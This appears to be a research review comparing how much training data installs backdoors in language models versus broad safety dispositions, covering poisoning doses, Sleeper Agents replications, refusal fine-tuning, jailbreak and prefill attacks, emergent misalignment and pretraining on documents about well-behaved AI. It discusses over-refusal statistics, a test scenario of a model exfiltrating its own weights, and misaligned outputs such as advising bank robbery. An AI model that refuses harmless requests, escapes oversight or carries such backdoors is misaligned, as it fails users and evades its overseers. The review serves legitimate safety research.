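Only the gibberish backdoor was tested at a series of smaller doses. It worked about as well at 0.01% as at 0.1%, and it clearly survived at 0.001%, or 1 million tokens. The lowest dose was 0.0001%, or 100,000 tokens. So gibberish probably needs between 100,000 and 1 million tokens to survive, and the 420,000 tokens that installed it in Souly and colleagues' base models fall inside that range. This very simple behaviour may need little or no more poison to survive later training than to be installed.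 Hu and colleagues' results suggest that one cannot expect the same of a more complex action.

The attack without a trigger is in some ways closer to a disposition, because it affects anyone who asks about the comparison. It survived at 100 million tokens, but no smaller dose was tested. The evaluation also used new questions about the same pairs as the poison, so it does not show a general change in what the model prefers or believes.

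Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, later repeated two of these attacks. To save computing power, they ran ten unrelated experiments inside a single pretraining run of 210 billion tokens. The poison that taught the model to repeat its prompt made up 0.1% of the data, and the poison that taught it to produce gibberish made up 0.01%. Both backdoors worked in their 1.5B model, and the prompt-repeating one worked even in a model with 179 million parameters. But they tested the models before any safety tuning, so they confirmed that the backdoors could be installed without testing whether they would survive later training.

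Another experiment in the same run bears more directly on survival, though it did not involve a backdoor. Bordt and Pawelczyk inserted benchmark questions with their answers early in pretraining, then trained on clean text for a long time. Most of the benefit disappeared, but questions that had appeared 144 times still gave a statistically significant advantage. Those that had appeared 12 or 36 times did not, but those that had appeared only four times did, which Bordt and Pawelczyk attribute to differences between the groups of questions. With that exception, the results fit the idea that a larger dose leaves a larger effect after later training.

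### Backdoors from fine-tuning

The best-known evidence that backdoors survive safety training comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave badly when a trigger was present, and could not remove the behaviour with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or training on deliberately difficult prompts. As *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* points out, they installed the backdoor after pretraining, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data. Their result therefore shows that a backdoor can survive once a model has thoroughly learned it, but doesn't establish the smallest amount of poison needed.

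In the replication *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, researchers installed a similar backdoor in five Llama models with 8 or 70 billion parameters, using 100,000 to 470,000 fine-tuning examples, half of them with the trigger. The backdoor initially worked 100% of the time in every model. Fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers mostly removed it from one model and failed on the other four. Training the models to talk like a pirate at least mostly removed it from four of the five, but the backdoor came back when the researchers trained the pirate style away.

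More training on the backdoor generally made it harder to remove, but the backdoor that survived every removal attempt was in the model that had received the smallest dose of the five. The choice of model, how the researchers produced the training answers and the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights) all affected survival, sometimes in the opposite direction from the original results. So even a precise dose would not predict survival without a description of both the training that installed the backdoor and the later training.

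Smaller fine-tuning doses have produced less durable backdoors. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), researchers installed a backdoor with 2,500 poisoned records of an agent at work, mixed with 2,500 clean ones. Fine-tuning on 5,000 more clean records cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 40% in a 7B model and 49% in a 3B model. Reinforcement learning then had little effect, as in Hu and colleagues' experiments, and the final rates were 44% and 55%.

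Later training can remove a backdoor even when it isn't aimed at it. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) installed backdoors that worked almost every time in an 8B model, then fine-tuned the model on a second, unrelated backdoor. This erased the original backdoor in about 56% of 115 such experiments, so a success rate near 100% at installation was a poor guide to whether a backdoor would survive.

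Preference optimisation can also switch off a strong backdoor, although it hardly affected the one in Hu and colleagues' agents. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2% of 4,500 refusal examples, or about 90 examples, gave a success rate above 90%. With a dose of 0.5%, clean preference optimisation then deactivated the backdoor. The results probably differ because this backdoor concerned harmful requests, which the preference data taught the model how to answer. Hu and colleagues used preference data from the same source, but their backdoor concerned computer commands, which that data had little to do with.

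## Small fine-tuning sets that change broad behaviour

A few hundred fine-tuning examples, about as many as a simple backdoor needs, can change how a model responds to a wide range of requests. This is the best evidence for the strongest interpretation of the poisoning result, that a safety disposition needs no more data than a backdoor. Some of the evidence comes from training models to refuse harmful requests, and some from an accidental finding that training models on narrow bad examples made them broadly malicious.

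### A few hundred refusals

The claim that a few hundred safety examples are enough goes back to Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. They fine-tuned three base models (LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B) on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples. Each safety example paired a harmful request with a safe reply, usually a refusal, written by GPT-3.5-Turbo.

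Bianchi and colleagues tested the models on malicious instructions, hate speech, controversial topics and dangerous physical advice. A separate model and OpenAI's moderation service each scored the harmfulness of the replies. Without safety data, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe replies to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that they checked by hand. Harmfulness began to fall with only 100 safety examples, and they judged 500 to 1,000 examples, about 2.4% to 4.8% of the training set, enough to reduce it substantially. Scores on general benchmarks hardly changed.

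The improvement did not carry over fully to new kinds of wording. Bianchi and colleagues rewrote their harmful questions as instructions, turning "How do I break into a house?" into a request for a step-by-step guide. When they trained on the original questions instead, the model complied with harmful instructions more often. A robust disposition shouldn't depend much on whether a request is phrased as a question. They also left open whether the number of examples needed stays constant as models grow.

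In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned eight base models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on 256 of Bianchi and colleagues' safety examples and 1,024 ordinary instructions. Afterwards, none of the models complied with more than about 10% of the direct harmful requests in either of two tests. The same dose therefore worked at every model size. But they tried no smaller dose, so the minimum could be well below 256 and could differ between models. Safety examples also made up 20% of this training set, a far higher share than in Bianchi and colleagues' experiments.

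On direct requests, the best of these models came close to a commercial developer's own assistant. One version of Llama-3.1-8B complied with 4% and 5% of harmful requests in the two tests and answered 80% of harmless questions that sounded harmful. Meta's assistant version of the same model complied with 7% and 4% of the harmful requests and answered 85% of the harmless questions.

Kim and Kim also used four harder benchmarks that include jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's refusals. Their Llama models did worse on these, complying with 20% to 25% of requests on average. A few hundred examples seem to be enough to teach a model to refuse plainly harmful requests, but not to refuse the same requests when they are worded as jailbreaks.

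### Over-refusal and the cues behind it

A model can also generalise too far from a small refusal set. Bianchi and colleagues' model, fine-tuned with 2,000 safety examples, refused more than half of 50 harmless questions from XSTest, including one about where to shoot a photo.

Kim and Kim traced much of this problem to the wording of the refusals. They split each safety reply into a refusal phrase, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and the reason for refusing. They trained models on the phrase alone, the reason alone or both, using safety sets of four sizes. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B. The last column gives the highest rate of compliance with harmful requests across both tests and all three kinds of reply.

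| Safety examples | Harmless questions answered after training on phrase only | Phrase and reason | Reason only | Highest compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48% | 39% | 71% | 6% |
| 512 | 32% | 37% | 75% | 4% |
| 1,024 | 24% | 36% | 71% | 3% |
| 2,048 | 16% | 35% | 70% | 2% |

Eight times as much data added little safety, because 256 examples had already brought compliance close to zero. But it made the model trained on refusal phrases alone much less useful, while the model trained on reasons stayed about the same. The pattern was less tidy elsewhere: in Qwen2.5-7B, the share of harmless questions answered after training on reasons fell from 65% to 54%. (Kim and Kim count any answer with a disclaimer as a refusal, so their over-refusal rates are not directly comparable with Bianchi and colleagues'.)

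Harmful training requests also contain harmless words, and the model can learn to refuse those too. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, tested this by removing the harmful part of each training request. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became one for help getting documents from a filing cabinet legally. Before fine-tuning, a version of Llama 3 modified to refuse very little refused fewer than 4% of these harmless versions. After fine-tuning on refusals alone, it refused all of them. When the training data also included harmless examples, it still refused 71%, and it refused 45% even when the requests were reworded to share much less with the originals.

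Xue and colleagues then paired the harmless versions with helpful answers and used them as training data. These 248 examples prevented over-refusal much better than about 22,000 ordinary instructions. The model trained with ordinary instructions refused 96% of school maths problems, while the one trained with the matched examples refused 1%. Safety fell modestly. On one benchmark, compliance with harmful requests rose from 1.4% to 8.0%, compared with 86% before any safety training.

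A model that refuses nearly every maths problem has changed its behaviour broadly, but it has not acquired a safety disposition. It would still score extremely well on a test containing only harmful requests, so a dose that succeeds on such a test may teach the model little more than to refuse. The large advantage of 248 matched examples also fits Clarke and colleagues' finding that clean data affects a backdoor most when it closely resembles the poisoned data. For both refusals and backdoors, the content of the other examples matters more than their number.

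*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that useful generalisation and over-refusal have the same cause. Training a model to refuse one request also makes it more likely to refuse another, roughly in proportion to how similarly the two requests affect its weights. Harmful requests are similar to each other in this sense, so training on a few refusals teaches the model to refuse many of them. Harmless requests that sound harmful are also similar to them, so the model becomes more likely to refuse those too.

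Lu and colleagues repeated Bianchi and colleagues' recipe on three newer models, using 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 safety examples. The two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, refused over 90% of harmful prompts, and a 1.5B model refused about 75%. However, the refusal rate for harmless prompts that sounded harmful exceeded 20%. In the 1.5B model, the estimated probability of refusing a question about how hurricanes form reached about 10% partway through training.

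### Refusals and the first few tokens

Refusal may need little data because training mainly has to change how a reply begins. Each token depends on the ones before it, and the most natural way to continue "I'm sorry, but" is with a refusal, which even a base model can write. Lu and colleagues therefore analyse only the first token, citing earlier work by Zhao and colleagues that found this token largely determines whether a reply is safe.

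Kim and Kim provide more direct evidence. When they moved the refusal phrase from the start of each training reply to the end, Llama's compliance with harmful requests stayed between 2% and 4%, but the share of harmless XSTest questions it answered rose from 39% to 60%. Putting the phrase at the start also made the model's first-token predictions more confident, both for harmful requests and for harmless ones that sounded harmful.

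A fixed opening can make a model answer fewer harmless questions even if the opening doesn't express a refusal. When Kim and Kim began every safety reply with "Thank you for asking!" and then gave only the reason, the model answered 44% of the harmless questions, compared with 71% without the greeting. A likely explanation is that any fixed opening gives the model a single choice to learn, between starting a safety reply and starting an ordinary one, and superficial features of the request can then influence that choice.

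This makes refusals vulnerable to attackers who write the first few words of a compliant answer and let the model continue. One remedy is to train the model to refuse even after such an opening. Xue and colleagues tested this on Llama 2. Even with harmless data in the training mix, the model refused 67% of their harmless requests, up from 22% before training. *DataRx* (2026) notes that later fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety, even when the data contains nothing harmful.

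The small dose needed for refusals may therefore be a poor predictor of the dose needed for other safety dispositions. Whether a model deceives its evaluators during a long task, for instance, probably doesn't depend on the first word it writes. Training would have to affect many decisions throughout the task.

### Tying safety to a secret prefix

One experiment used a backdoor to make a model safer, which allows a fairly direct comparison between the two kinds of dose. *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence for companies that let customers fine-tune their models. A customer can remove a model's refusals by uploading a small number of harmful examples. To prevent this, the company adds 11 safety examples to the customer's data, one for each category of harm in the paper's benchmark. Each example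 begins with the same secret prefix of 150 random tokens, which the company also places before every prompt when the model is in use.

They tested this on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 100 harmful examples from the customer. They measured the attack success rate as the share of 275 harmful questions to which the model replied without a standard refusal phrase.

| Fine-tuning data | Prefix present in the test | Attack success rate |
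|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | no | 3.3% |
| 100 harmful examples | no | 94.9% |
| 100 harmful and 11 safety examples without the prefix | no | 34.9% |
| 100 harmful and 11 safety examples without the prefix | yes | 33.1% |
| 100 harmful and 11 safety examples with the prefix | yes | 3.6% |
| 100 harmful and 11 safety examples with the prefix | no | 26.2% |

With the prefix, 11 examples almost fully restored the original model's refusals, but when the same examples were used without it, the model still failed to refuse more than a third of the harmful questions. The difference was larger in GPT-3.5-Turbo, where the attack success rate was 14.9% with the prefix and 60.0% without. This supports the idea that a backdoor needs less data than a general disposition, at least when both are trained in the same model and in the same way.

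Contrary text probably explains much of the gap. Without the prefix, the 11 refusals compete with 100 examples of compliance in the same context. Adding the prefix to the refusals lets the model learn to refuse when it is present and comply when it is absent. Wang, Li and colleagues suggest that the harmful examples may even strengthen the link between the prefix and refusal by showing compliance without the prefix.

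The separation between the two contexts was far from complete, though. When the researchers tested the model without the prefix, it failed to refuse 26% of harmful questions, fewer than after training without the prefix at all. Most of the safe behaviour therefore appeared even without its trigger. A well-made backdoor would not do this, so the experiment lies somewhere between a backdoor and a broad change in behaviour.

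It is harder to say how many examples would match this result without a prefix, because Wang, Li and colleagues didn't test more than 11. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that adding 2,483 safety examples with no secret prefix, while fine-tuning the same Llama model on maths problems, brought the attack success rate close to zero. The maths data contained no harmful answers to overcome, and 2,483 was the size of the available safety set, so this result doesn't show that the prefix reduces the required dose by a factor of more than 200.

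In a closer comparison, Wang, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 harmless examples of summarising dialogue. This raised the attack success rate from 3.3% to 6.6%. Using 55 safety examples with the prefix brought it down to 0.7%. They did not run the same test without the prefix.

Both studies began with a model that Meta had already trained to refuse. Their doses therefore measure how much data it takes to preserve or restore refusals, not how much it takes to teach a model to refuse for the first time. Wang, Li and colleagues say it is unclear whether their method would work for a pretrained model without safety training.

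### Emergent misalignment

Small fine-tuning sets can also make a model broadly worse. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained models on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the models also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on this work, reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The effect did not appear when the code was secure, or when the examples presented insecure code as educational, so the code alone can't explain it. The models seem to have generalised from what the code implied about the assistant that wrote it.

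In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect by training models on bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and paired them with wrong answers. After training on the wrong car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Correct advice in the same fields had no such effect. Models without safety training became misaligned to a similar degree, so the effect does not depend on undoing safety training.

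A few hundred fine-tuning examples can be enough to change a model's behaviour broadly. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice. The fine-tuned model answered 44 questions ten times each, and another model rated about 45% of the answers misaligned. Before fine-tuning, more than 95% were aligned. Training on a random 5% of the examples, or about 295, produced a slightly higher rate of misalignment than the full set, but training on 1%, or 59 examples, had only a small effect.

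Training on 59 examples may have failed more because it was too short than because there was too little data. Olmo was trained in batches of 16, so 59 examples would fill only four batches. The learning rate normally took ten steps to reach its maximum, so if Paulo and colleagues kept that schedule, training ended before the rate got there. When they repeated examples to keep the number of updates constant, training on the most influential 1% recovered most of the misalignment, while training on the least influential 1% had almost no effect. So 59 examples can be enough if they are the most influential ones and the model is trained on each about 100 times. This recalls Souly and colleagues' hypothesis that the number of updates on poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned examples.

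The choice of examples mattered at larger doses too. Paulo and colleagues estimated each example's influence on misalignment, then retrained models on different selections. One selection of 5% of the examples led to a misalignment rate of up to 60%, and another to only 20%. The most influential examples often differed between models. The number of examples is therefore a poor predictor of the effect, even when they all come from the same dataset and teach the same kind of bad advice.

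How broad the change is depends on the questions asked. Many of the 44 questions ask for advice, and the training examples also contain advice. Paulo and colleagues found more misalignment on questions about safety and harm, which often ask for advice, than on questions about the model's worldview, which are furthest from the training data. The overall figure of 45% therefore combines results on questions close to the training data with results on more distant ones.

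A misalignment rate of a few per cent might simply mean that fine-tuning has disturbed the model. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that this field needs stronger evidence, describes models fine-tuned on harmless but unusual preferences. Those trained on aesthetic preferences gave misaligned answers in 5.9% of their coherent replies, and those trained on scatological preferences did so in 4.5%. An earlier study found a rate of about 4% in models trained on insecure code. Disturbance is a much less convincing explanation for a rate of 45%, especially as fine-tuning on correct advice did not misalign OpenAI's models.

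About 295 examples of bad advice can therefore shift behaviour well beyond the subject of the training data. If each example were 500 tokens long, the set would contain about 150,000 tokens, roughly a third as many as the 250 documents that installed Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor. This is some evidence against the idea that a broad disposition always needs at least as much data as a backdoor. But the models, training stages and learning rates all differ, and developers want to avoid this disposition.

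### Selecting a behaviour and building one

These small doses are easier to understand if fine-tuning mostly *selects* behaviour that a model can already produce. Pretraining exposes a model to text by helpful people, cautious people, criminals and internet trolls, and a few hundred examples may be enough to make it write like one of these groups by default. Installing a gibberish backdoor instead requires *building* a behaviour that pretraining left out.

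Refusals offer good evidence for selection. Kim and Kim gave three base models a prompt containing three ordinary examples of an assistant's replies and two safety examples. The models complied with at most 7% of direct harmful requests. They had not been fine-tuned, so they must already have been able to recognise and refuse such requests. However, the experiment only compared different kinds of safety example, so it doesn't show how much the two examples added to the rest of the prompt.

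Bianchi and colleagues found similar evidence in their model trained without safety data. It usually gave a safe answer when asked whether it agreed with a hateful claim, but complied when told to write an argument for the same claim. The model could already object, but its training had taught it to follow instructions. Adding safety examples may mainly have taught it when to object.

The best evidence on emergent misalignment comes from GPT-4o's internal activity, which Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues broke into simpler components using a tool called a sparse autoencoder. They trained the autoencoder on the activity that pretraining text produced in the model, then looked for components that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice. One of these, which they named the "toxic persona", had an especially strong effect on misalignment. Increasing it in the original GPT-4o caused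 misalignment without fine-tuning, and reducing it in the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment.

Two of their other results support the same conclusion. Reinforcement learning also caused broad misalignment in a reasoning model, although the model received only a score for each answer and no bad answers to imitate. A score carries little information, so it seems more likely to strengthen an existing pattern than to build a new one. Fine-tuning on about 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment in a model trained on insecure code, which suggests that the model's earlier behaviour had remained available.

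The patterns may not have come from pretraining alone, because GPT-4o had also been through post-training. Models without safety training also became misaligned, which makes post-training a less likely source, but those models had still learned to act as assistants. Selection doesn't explain every result either. Refusals learned from questions transferred imperfectly to instructions, and Paulo and colleagues' least influential examples were also worse at teaching the narrow bad advice. Some of the differences between training sets therefore come from how well the model learns the training task.

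A more direct test would compare two base models, one pretrained normally and the other on a corpus with refusals and similar objections removed. If 256 safety examples worked in the first model but not in the second, the extra data the second needed would give an estimate of what pretraining had contributed. The number of fine-tuning examples doesn't include that contribution, which could amount to billions of tokens and could grow with the corpus even if the number of examples stayed the same. A disposition could therefore need a fixed number of fine-tuning examples while still depending on a fixed share of the pretraining data.

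How well small fine-tuning sets work for other dispositions probably depends on the base model's pretraining data. Objections to burglary are common in human writing, so a model needs little fine-tuning to produce one. Text in which an AI system calmly accepts being shut down is presumably much rarer, so a few hundred examples may have less pretrained behaviour to draw out.

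## Pretraining on billions of tokens about well-behaved AI

Where the web has little text about AI systems behaving well, a developer can generate it. In a study at the ICML 2026 machine learning conference, Tice and colleagues mixed about 7.5 million such documents into the training of a base model with 6.9 billion parameters. The model then chose the misaligned action in 9% of test scenarios, compared with 45% for a model trained without them. The documents contained about 5.5 billion tokens, roughly 13,000 times as many as in the 250 documents that install a gibberish backdoor.

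### The documents and the two-choice test

Tice and colleagues first built the test. They had Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, turn the risks discussed in a collection of AI safety texts into questions. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions, one aligned and one misaligned. In one, a model finds a vulnerability that would let it copy its own weights to an outside server, and can either exploit it or report it. The misaligned action usually has an obvious attraction. A model that guessed at random would choose the misaligned action half the time. Small models often favour whichever option comes first, so the researchers asked each question in four wordings and with the answers in both orders.

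The questions form two sets. The first has 2,671 questions based on blog posts, essays and podcast transcripts. For each of these, language models wrote an average of 2,815 documents, including mock research papers, news articles, textbook chapters and film plots, in which an AI faces a similar situation, takes the aligned action and explains why it avoided the other one. The second set has 1,503 questions based on an AI safety textbook. These have no matching documents, so they test whether the effect extends beyond the scenarios in the training text. They test this only for fairly similar questions, because the same model wrote both sets in the same format and a textbook on AI safety covers many of the same risks.

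The researchers trained every model on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. In the main version, the alignment documents added 5 billion tokens to the first stage and 500 million to the second, or about 1% of each. The researchers also trained three comparison models: one without added documents, one on text filtered by their blocklist to remove most discussion of AI, and one with the same amount of added text about misaligned AI. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

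| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |

The alignment documents worked about as well on the second set as on the first, so the model learned something that covers at least this family of questions, rather than just memorising an answer to each scenario.

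The starting point of 45% is harder to interpret because it is close to chance. Some of the bad choices made by the model trained without added documents may reflect confusion about the question, or a tendency to pick one letter, more than a leaning towards misalignment. That model had the strongest preference for one answer position.

Existing text about AI seems to have interfered surprisingly little with the alignment documents. The blocklist flagged about 46 billion tokens, more than eight times the amount of alignment text. Removing the flagged text before adding the alignment documents lowered the rate on the first set from 9% to 4%, and the advantage largely disappeared after post-training. If the flagged text had strongly diluted the alignment documents, removing it should have helped more. But much of that text is probably neutral, so it may never have weakened their effect much.

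Documents about misaligned AI had a weak effect in the main version, raising the rate by 6 points on one set and not at all on the other. They had a much larger effect when Tice and colleagues added 500 million tokens of them at a single stage. The rate on the first set rose to 67% when they added the documents in midtraining alone, and to 73.5% when they added them after midtraining. The main version used eleven times as much of this text, spread through the whole of training. Its model even became more aligned early in midtraining, while it was still receiving text about misaligned AI, and the researchers have no clear explanation. The total amount of text was therefore a poor guide to its effect, even for the same kind of content.

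### Adding the documents late

The same question of timing arises for the alignment documents, where it also matters whether the effect survives post-training. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned each model on two passes through 2.15 million conversations, about 4 billion tokens in total. They then used preference optimisation on about 270,000 pairs of answers, but no reinforcement learning. They tested the resulting assistants with and without a system prompt (an instruction placed before the user's message) that told the model it was a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

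The next table compares four models on the questions with matching documents. The last model was trained on its alignment documents in an extra stage after midtraining. That stage consisted of 500 million tokens of these documents and 500 million tokens of ordinary midtraining data.

| When the model saw alignment documents | Amount | Base model | After post-training, no system prompt | After post-training, with system prompt |
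|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Throughout pretraining and midtraining | 5.5 billion tokens | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| During midtraining only | 500 million tokens | 6.0% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
| After midtraining | 500 million tokens | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |

With the system prompt, the model trained on alignment documents throughout chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model that never saw them. The model that saw them only late in training did about as well with an eleventh of the text. Without the prompt, it did 2 percentage points worse than the model trained on them throughout, but this difference could easily be chance because each version was trained only once.

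Adding the same quantity of alignment documents during midtraining was clearly less effective than adding them in the late stage. The difference could come from density, because alignment documents made up half of the late stage but only 1% of midtraining. It could also come from order, because the late stage came last before post-training. The experiment changed density and order together, so it cannot show whether the effect depends on the number of alignment documents or on their share of the training data.

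Comparing the late stage with midtraining bears on Souly and colleagues' hypothesis that the number of updates matters more than the number of examples. At about 4.2 million tokens per update, the late stage took only about 240 updates, while midtraining took about 12,000. If it were best to spread a fixed amount of safety text thinly over many updates, the midtraining version should have done better. Recency may have outweighed the number of updates, so this result doesn't refute the hypothesis, but it gives developers little reason to avoid concentrating safety text in a short final stage.

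All three models that saw alignment documents got worse during post-training when tested without the system prompt. The late version went from 0.9% to 15.2%. Tice and colleagues think this is because the safety examples in their post-training data mostly concern misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, whereas the documents and the test concern deception and power-seeking by the AI itself. This mismatch also makes it unfair to conclude that documents work better than post-training.

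The finished version of Olmo 3 7B, which was never trained on these documents, scored 15.2% without a system prompt and 13.3% with one. It trained on more than ten times as much text and is much better at most tasks. An ordinary training process can therefore reach roughly the same score as the late version, at least without a system prompt, and part of what the test measures may be general ability. Not every model needs 500 million tokens of these documents to score low on this test.

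### What the change covered

A strong model can easily recognise the right answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action on under 1% of questions when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and on 99% when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. This supports using the questions to test which role a model adopts. It also means a model could do well by following a simple rule, such as choosing whichever option defers more to humans. The more deferential option is never wrong in these scenarios, so the test would miss excessive caution, just as a test made up only of harmful requests misses over-refusal.

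A personality test gave more mixed results. Tice and colleagues gave their models about 8,000 multiple-choice questions addressed to an AI system. The base model trained on alignment documents scored lower on Machiavellianism and psychopathy than the model trained on ordinary text. Its scores for ordinary traits such as agreeableness and conscientiousness hardly changed, and post-training removed most of the differences between models. Training on billions of tokens about high-stakes decisions apparently changed the model's predictions of how an AI would act in such decisions, but otherwise had little effect on its character.

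The documents also had a modest cost. Average performance on seven capability tests fell from 49% to 45% in the model that saw them throughout, and to 47% in the other two. The losses were uneven. The first model fell from 85% to 74% on easy science questions and from 66% to 55% on questions about everyday physical situations, but followed instructions as well as before. In a similar model trained on filtered text, neither of those two scores fell by more than a point, though its maths score dropped from 35% to 24%. This looks partly like random variation between training runs. At about $35,000 per model, the researchers could not afford to repeat runs to find out. (The text itself was cheap: generating a billion tokens with commercial models cost about $500.)

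Later training on harmless material did not undo the effect. Tice and colleagues trained the finished assistants on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming, and misalignment rates generally stayed at their post-training levels. In a draft of the paper, they had reported that after a shorter run, models drifted back towards the rates they had before post-training, but they withdrew that claim when a larger run failed to reproduce it. There is therefore no good evidence here that the alignment documents move a model back towards good behaviour.

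The tokens about well-behaved AI also did not protect the model against emergent misalignment. The researchers fine-tuned their four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. All of them became broadly misaligned, and none was consistently more resistant than the others. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the model that had seen 5.5 billion of these tokens recommended "absolute censorship". Since about 295 examples of bad career advice were enough to misalign Olmo 3 7B, a tiny number of bad examples at the end of training may outweigh a very large number of good ones in pretraining.

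### How much of the text was necessary

The main experiments used only two doses, 500 million and 5.5 billion tokens. Both were sufficient, but the minimum could be far lower. The late version used the smaller dose, which is about 1,200 times the 420,000 tokens of the gibberish backdoor. However, nobody tried to reduce the late version's dose, while Souly and colleagues had narrowed down the backdoor's minimum to within a factor of 2.5. We can therefore infer almost nothing from the ratio about how much more data a disposition needs.

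The late dose comes to about 190,000 tokens for each of the 2,671 questions with matching documents, less than half of what the backdoor took. That would be quite little text if the model had learned each scenario separately, as it might learn 2,671 different backdoors. But it did equally well on scenarios without documents, so much of what it learned probably came from what the scenarios have in common, and a good deal of the text may have been redundant.

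In an appendix, Tice and colleagues also report testing their models every 2,000 updates during midtraining. Misalignment rates usually reached their final level fairly early, which they take as some evidence that much less data would have been enough. The first test came after about 8.4 billion tokens, of which roughly 84 million would have been from alignment documents. Those 84 million tokens are still 200 times the backdoor dose, and the tests could not have detected an earlier change. The tests also covered only base models. The midtraining version had a misalignment rate of 6% before post-training and 24% after it, so a dose that is enough to change the base model might have little effect on the final assistant.

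Two other sets of documents did much worse than the targeted documents when added in midtraining, even though both were large. The first had 881 million tokens and consisted of 5,219 works of public-domain fiction, such as *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to include a kind and steadfast AI companion. The second had 346 million tokens and consisted of 28,872 stories about a virtuous character with an invented name, and the researchers then told the model that it was that character. The second set did lower misalignment compared with ordinary training, which is some evidence that the method can attach good behaviour to a new persona.

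The stories may have failed because most of their tokens go to plot and scenery. They also involve gentler situations than the test does. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that the targeted documents may have worked mainly because they resemble the test questions. This complicates any estimate of dose, because a developer doesn't know in advance which situations a model will face. A developer who hasn't seen the test might need more text, more varied text or both.

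When the paper was still a draft, one commenter suspected that the documents' similarity to the test explained much of the effect, and that their content mattered more than when the model saw them. He suggested training an ordinary base model on the same documents just before post-training. The researchers replied that they wanted to find out exactly how much data is needed at each stage. They still saw an advantage in adding the documents early, because further fine-tuning often damages capabilities and developers may want to reserve the last steps of training for those. One of the researchers also roughly estimated that the stories about the invented character contained perhaps a twentieth as much direct description of good behaviour as the targeted documents, which would make 346 million tokens of stories equivalent to only about 17 million tokens of targeted text.

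The final paper's late version is close to the experiment the commenter proposed, and it mostly supports him. The paper still lacks a study of dose, although other researchers have since tried the same documents in larger models.

### A smaller dose aimed at compassion

Much less text can produce a large change in a value, at least for a while. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained Llama 3.1 8B on documents about compassion for animals. They report using about 2,500 to 5,400 documents, or 3 million to 5.12 million tokens, depending on the experiment. That is 7 to 12 times the backdoor dose in tokens, but about a hundredth of the late dose in the alignment experiments.

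The documents present attention to animal welfare as something that competent institutions do and that brings better results, without ever telling the reader to care about animals. Many of them add that helpful, honest and harmless AI systems naturally develop empathy for non-human beings. In a separate comparison, documents with this link to AI made the model noticeably more compassionate than similar documents without it.

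Brazilek and Tidmarsh measured compassion with 26 open questions. Another language model marked each answer on up to 13 points, such as whether the answer considered the animals' interests or offered a less harmful alternative. The score is the average share of points passed. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained one model on the documents and another on question-and-answer pairs on the same theme, compared the two, then fine-tuned both on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals.

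| Ordinary examples afterwards | Score after training on documents | Score after training on question-and-answer pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents' advantage shrank from 36 points to 6 after 2,500 ordinary examples, and the half-point gap after 5,000 was not statistically significant. The paper's list of contributions still describes the increase in compassion as robust to later fine-tuning, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. Its abstract more accurately states that the advantage disappears.

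However, both models in this comparison had trained on text in favour of animals. Their equal scores show that documents no longer had an advantage over question-and-answer pairs, but both models could still have been more compassionate than one trained on neither. Another experiment used a better control, a model trained on documents about urban density. The model trained on animal documents showed more compassion towards humans than this control, although its documents never mentioned humans, and the difference remained significant after ordinary fine-tuning. So a few thousand documents may have a lasting effect that generalises, but most of the initial effect is fragile.

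The model that writes the documents can matter, as well as the number of documents. With identical templates, documents by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite led to a score of 46.7%, compared with 38.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.3% for Grok 4 Fast. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that Gemini may produce better data for this purpose. But the same Gemini model also marked the answers and may have favoured a style learned from its own documents, and there was only one training run for each writer.

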